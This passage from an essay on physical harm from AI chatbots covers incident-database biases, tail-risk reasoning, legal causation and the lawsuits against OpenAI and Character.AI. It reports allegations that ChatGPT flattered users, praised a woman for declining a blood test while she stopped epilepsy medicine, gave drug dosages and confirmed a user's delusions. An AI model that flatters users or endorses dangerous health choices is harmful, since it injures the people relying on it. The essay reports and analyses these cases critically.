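| People in command | 293 in three shootdowns, well established; none involved a language model | nuclear war | whole countries, through a few leaders | minutes | moderate, if an independent source exists | separate sensors and time to check |
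| The user | a few dozen alleged, none proven in court | a small added risk for hundreds of millions | about 800 million a week | hours to months | low, unless someone finds the messages | the model's training, monitoring, other people |
| Other people hired, deceived or assisted | one well established, after a human's hoax call; AI's part in others only alleged | an engineered pandemic | thousands of possible recruits, any number of victims | minutes to months | moderate, since any recruit may talk | refusals, suspicion, checks on orders and payments |

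An explosion at a plant leaves wreckage in one place, and investigators arrive the same day. Fifty deaths from the same wrong medical advice might happen in fifty homes over several months, with a different doctor signing each death certificate, and possibly nobody would connect them. But because the harm spreads slowly, a company that discovers a dangerous reply can correct it before most users have seen it.

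### Why advice has no interlock

Software that controls a valve can use a sensor to check whether anyone is in the drain area, but no sensor can tell whether a sentence is dangerous. "You can stop taking the tablets now" is good advice for someone who has finished a course of antibiotics, but it could kill someone who takes tablets for epilepsy. The software usually has only what the user typed to tell the two cases apart, and a filter that blocked the sentence would block it for both. Once the user has read the advice, nothing physically prevents her from following it.

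Society does restrict access to some of the means. Pharmacists won't hand over certain drugs without a prescription. British shops have had to sell paracetamol in small packs since 1998, and deaths from paracetamol overdoses fell afterwards. Like the sensor, these barriers work wherever the idea came from. But they don't help when the harm comes from stopping something, as when Bowen Wan gave up her epilepsy medicine, which she could do without anyone's permission.

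According to Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice*, the parents allege that ChatGPT praised their daughter for declining a blood test that could have shown her medication levels falling. The test might have served the same purpose as a safety interlock on a machine, because it measures the drug directly. If the allegation is true, the conversation removed the only check that was independent of ChatGPT's advice.

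A machine's controller carries out every valid command, whereas most people ignore much of the advice they get and would refuse to drink a caustic chemical. Words are therefore an unreliable way to cause any particular injury, but they can still cause many injuries when hundreds of millions of people read them.

### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. According to TechRound (2026), it logged 346 cases in 2025, of which 179 were deepfakes (faked images, video or voices). Deepfakes mostly defraud or humiliate people without injuring them, so the total is a poor measure of physical harm.

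One older classification in the AI Incident Database sorts cases by type of harm, but it covers only a small part of the collection. It has 17 incidents of harm to physical health or safety, 18 of psychological harm and 12 of financial harm. The 17 include near misses, and the count doesn't separate harm through machines, such as a driverless car hitting someone, from harm through words, such as a chatbot recommending the wrong salt.

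In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reports a steady rise in incidents such as deepfake scams and chatbot-induced delusions. But Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told TIME that grouping incidents involving cars with those involving chatbots makes trends very hard to see. He and his colleagues have built an MIT tracker that uses a language model to rate the severity of each case. Users can pick out cases of severe physical harm, but nobody has fully validated the ratings, and the tracker relies on reports submitted by the public and experts.

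The OECD runs a similar monitor, which finds its cases by scanning the news, so its results depend on what journalists cover. News coverage also affects the AI Incident Database. According to the database (2026), deepfake scams are prominent in its intake because they are prominent in reporting. Counts of "serious" incidents include much more than injuries, under both the OECD's definition and the one in Globaia's *Real-world incident record*.

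Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrong advice kills 200 people in a year and machines kill 10. If a database records 5% of the deaths from advice and 90% of the deaths from machines, it will contain 10 deaths from advice and 9 from machines. A reader would conclude that the two are about equally dangerous, although advice killed 20 times as many people.

More entries in an incident database don't necessarily mean more harm. The AI Incident Database (2026) added up to 148 incidents (numbers 1471 to 1618) from May to July 2026, compared with an average of about 87 a quarter in 2025. Some of the rise may reflect more harm, and some may come from more reporters covering the subject or more volunteers entering cases.

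Counting lawsuits has its own biases. A family sues only if it finds the messages, lives somewhere that allows such a claim and can get a lawyer, who will usually want a defendant with money. Filings also come in batches. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three new suits against the company. October's total therefore reflects when lawyers filed, not when people were harmed. One event can also lead to several suits. There are two over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, and at least three over the Florida State University shooting.

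### Why past cases are a poor guide to the largest disasters

Leaks at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed very few people before December 1984, when one night's leak killed thousands. Anyone who had estimated the danger from the plant's past deaths would have underestimated it by a factor of a thousand or more.

Public chatbots of the present kind have existed for about four years, and none has caused a disaster with a million deaths. Even if the chance of such a disaster were 53% every year, there would be about a 5% chance of four years without one (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). No reasonable estimate is that high, but the reasons come from studying how such a disaster would have to unfold, and the four-year record adds very little to them.

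A rare event can also dominate the average without appearing in the record. If the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people is one in 1,000 each year, the average toll is 10,000 deaths a year, far more than the few dozen alleged so far. Yet the chance that four years pass without such a disaster is 99.6%. If the yearly chance were one in 10 million, the average would be one death a year and the record would look the same, so a count of past deaths can't show which probability is right.

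We can learn a bit more from near misses. The NORAD false alarms killed nobody, but they showed how often the warning system failed and what caught the failures. All of these records describe older systems, though. A count from 2025 covers models that had not yet completed a simulated industrial attack, and a newer model has now completed one.

### Who caused the injury when a person acted in between?

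Suppose a man should take a medicine once a week. He asks a chatbot for the dose, follows its advice to take a tablet every day, and dies. His family sues the developer. The rules vary between countries and US states, but courts generally consider whether he would have died without the chatbot's answer (but-for cause), whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether a later act broke the causal link between the answer and his death (an intervening act).

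The chatbot's answer is a but-for cause if he would have lived without it, even if it wasn't the only cause. If he had already misread the label and only wanted confirmation, he might have taken the tablets daily anyway. That would make a civil case harder for his family, who normally have to show that he would more likely than not have lived without the answer. In California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are, courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which usually includes the but-for test.

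Sometimes the only evidence is that a mistake raises the risk of death by some ratio *R*. The share of deaths among the people affected that would not otherwise have happened is then

(*R* − 1) / *R*.

If a daily dose triples the risk, the share is two-thirds, and the family would pass the more-likely-than-not test. If it raises the risk by half, the share is only one-third, and they would fail. So would every other family in their position, although the mistake really did cause one death in three. The estimated 34% rise in deaths at hospitals hit by ransomware works out at about 25%, so that figure alone couldn't win a case for any one patient's relatives. (The formula treats each extra death as one that would otherwise not have happened at all, and evidence about the particular patient can change the answer.)

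Harm is foreseeable if the developer should have expected that general kind of harm, even if nobody predicted this man or this drug. OpenAI said in January that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day (CNA, *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice*, 2026). With that many questions, a developer could expect somebody to ask about a dose and follow the answer.

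An intervening act is something a person does between the defendant's conduct and the injury, and some such acts "break the chain", meaning the law no longer blames the defendant for what followed. The man swallowed the tablets himself, but because he believed the answer, and people ask about doses to follow the answer. His act probably doesn't break the chain. It might if a pharmacist had told him plainly that the dose was dangerous and he had ignored the warning. The developer's case would be stronger if he had asked for a dangerous dose because he wanted to die, since courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, with exceptions. It would be stronger still if his nephew had asked and then poisoned him.

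### The plaintiffs' theory

The families' lawyers mostly argue that the chatbot is a badly designed product. In many places a company is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. In the United States, a claim about design is also more likely to avoid defences based on the constitutional protection of speech and on Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

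The alleged defects include replies that flatter the user, too little safety testing and a lack of safety features, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The suit over Sam Nelson's overdose also alleges that ChatGPT stored details of his drug use in its memory and gave dosages in language that mimicked a doctor's. In the example of the weekly medicine, lawyers would probably ask why the software answered so confidently and why nothing checked the dose against a standard reference.

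This theory also addresses the intervening act. If a product is defective because it encourages people to do dangerous things, then a user's decision to do one is a result of the defect, not a separate cause. The federal complaint over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death alleges that the killings would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT.

Four of eight early cases against OpenAI also allege that the company broke California's criminal ban on deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Nelson suit cites a California law that stops AI companies from arguing that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously, but the family still has to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

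### The companies' defence

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product. National Law Review reports that the company calls it a "software based service" in its filings, and product liability traditionally doesn't cover services. OpenAI has a respectable precedent on its side. In 1991 a US appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, partly because authors and publishers might otherwise be afraid to share them. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. I think an answer about one man's dose falls somewhere between the book and the charts.

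Free speech could matter even more. AEI, an American think tank, argues that most claims of this kind would fail if the US constitution protects a chatbot's output. It also says that causation has to be argued case by case because many factors influence suicide. Similarly, in Homeland Security Newswire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*, John Wihbey of Northeastern University doubts that the suits will transform the industry as tobacco litigation did.

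OpenAI also blames misuse, attributing the harm to Adam Raine's "unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" in its reply to his parents (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The company points out that, in its terms, it bans requests for advice on self-harm and tells users not to treat the output as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the boy had used ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act.

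In the Florida State cases, OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The company also says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

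The strength of each side's arguments depends on the case. The misuse argument is weak for the man who asked an ordinary question about his medicine, because a sentence in the terms of service does little to offset a confident reply. It is stronger when the user disguised his purpose. The argument about crime is strongest when the chatbot only gave public facts to someone who hid his intentions, and much weaker when its replies confirmed a delusion about the future victim.

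### *Garcia* and its settlement

The leading ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Sewell Setzer's mother brought against Character.AI's developer, its founders and Google. On 21 May 2025, Florida federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the suit to continue. She held that Character.AI is a product where the claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). She also held that the mother had properly alleged a duty of care.

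The companies argued that the Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway let them raise the users' rights but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. Google also had to stay in the case, because the complaint plausibly alleged that it had supplied a component and knowingly helped. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, points out that a ruling like this tests only whether the allegations would support a claim, not whether they are true.

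The court will make no such finding because the case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The parties to a related suit in Colorado agreed in principle to settle in January 2026. The settlements don't establish that the chatbot caused either death, since a company may settle even a claim it expects to win, to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

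A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, considers the possibilities that early wins will give plaintiffs false hope or that the volume of suits will destroy the AI industry. The second seems unlikely to me while the companies can afford to settle, but a small developer might not survive even one suit.

### The suits against OpenAI

In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve Californian cases against OpenAI, including the Raine and Adams cases. The *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lets one judge manage them but does not decide who was at fault. Wan's parents filed their suit in the same court on 27 October. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence. City News Service reported that no court had yet ruled on the allegations.

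Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that case because the estate of Soelberg's mother was already suing in state court. Seeborg refused in April. His decision was about overlapping cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but one of his reasons bears on causation. As quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's suicide. The same messages could therefore be a legal cause of one death but not the other.

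Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November, in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, that the families suing over the Florida State shooting have amended their complaints and that OpenAI has again asked the court to dismiss them. The ruling on that motion could be the first clear decision on whether a user's crime breaks the chain of causation.

The closest a jury has come to ruling on these theories is in a case about social media. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars. On 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, but Meta expects to win on appeal. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge accepted that the harm came from the platforms' design and not from what people had posted. That distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot, because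 its design produces the content.

### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles some questions that American courts have yet to settle. It requires member states to treat software as a product, even when a business supplies it for free. Free, open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. The directive applies to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). Older products stay under the old rules, so the release date of a particular model could decide a case.

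Compensation covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The family in the dosing example would not have to show that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. Several rules make that easier:

- If their claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
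- Once they have shown a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind that typically follows from it.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although some countries may remove that defence. The defence would be hard to use for a wrong dose, since people in the industry know that language models produce false information.

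Under the directive, a pharmacist's failure to notice the mistake would not reduce what the developer owes the family, but the man's own fault could reduce it, even to nothing. Terms of service can't exclude liability, so the clause OpenAI cited against the Raines would not work as a disclaimer in Europe. A court might still consider it when deciding how a reasonable person would use the product.

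The directive has a large gap, however, because its preamble lists AI systems among the software it covers but adds that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's top court applied the older rules to an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader was hurt, and the court held that wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gives someone a wrong dose, its developer will say that this is the same as the newspaper's wrong advice. The victim's family will say that the newspaper only printed a mistake, whereas the software produced one, which is a malfunction. I find the family's argument better, but nobody can be confident about it until a court decides.

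This doubt doesn't arise when software moves a machine. A hacker might exploit a controller's poor security to open a valve and injure a cleaner. The controller is clearly a product, and cybersecurity requirements are considered in deciding whether it was defective. The hacker's crime doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.
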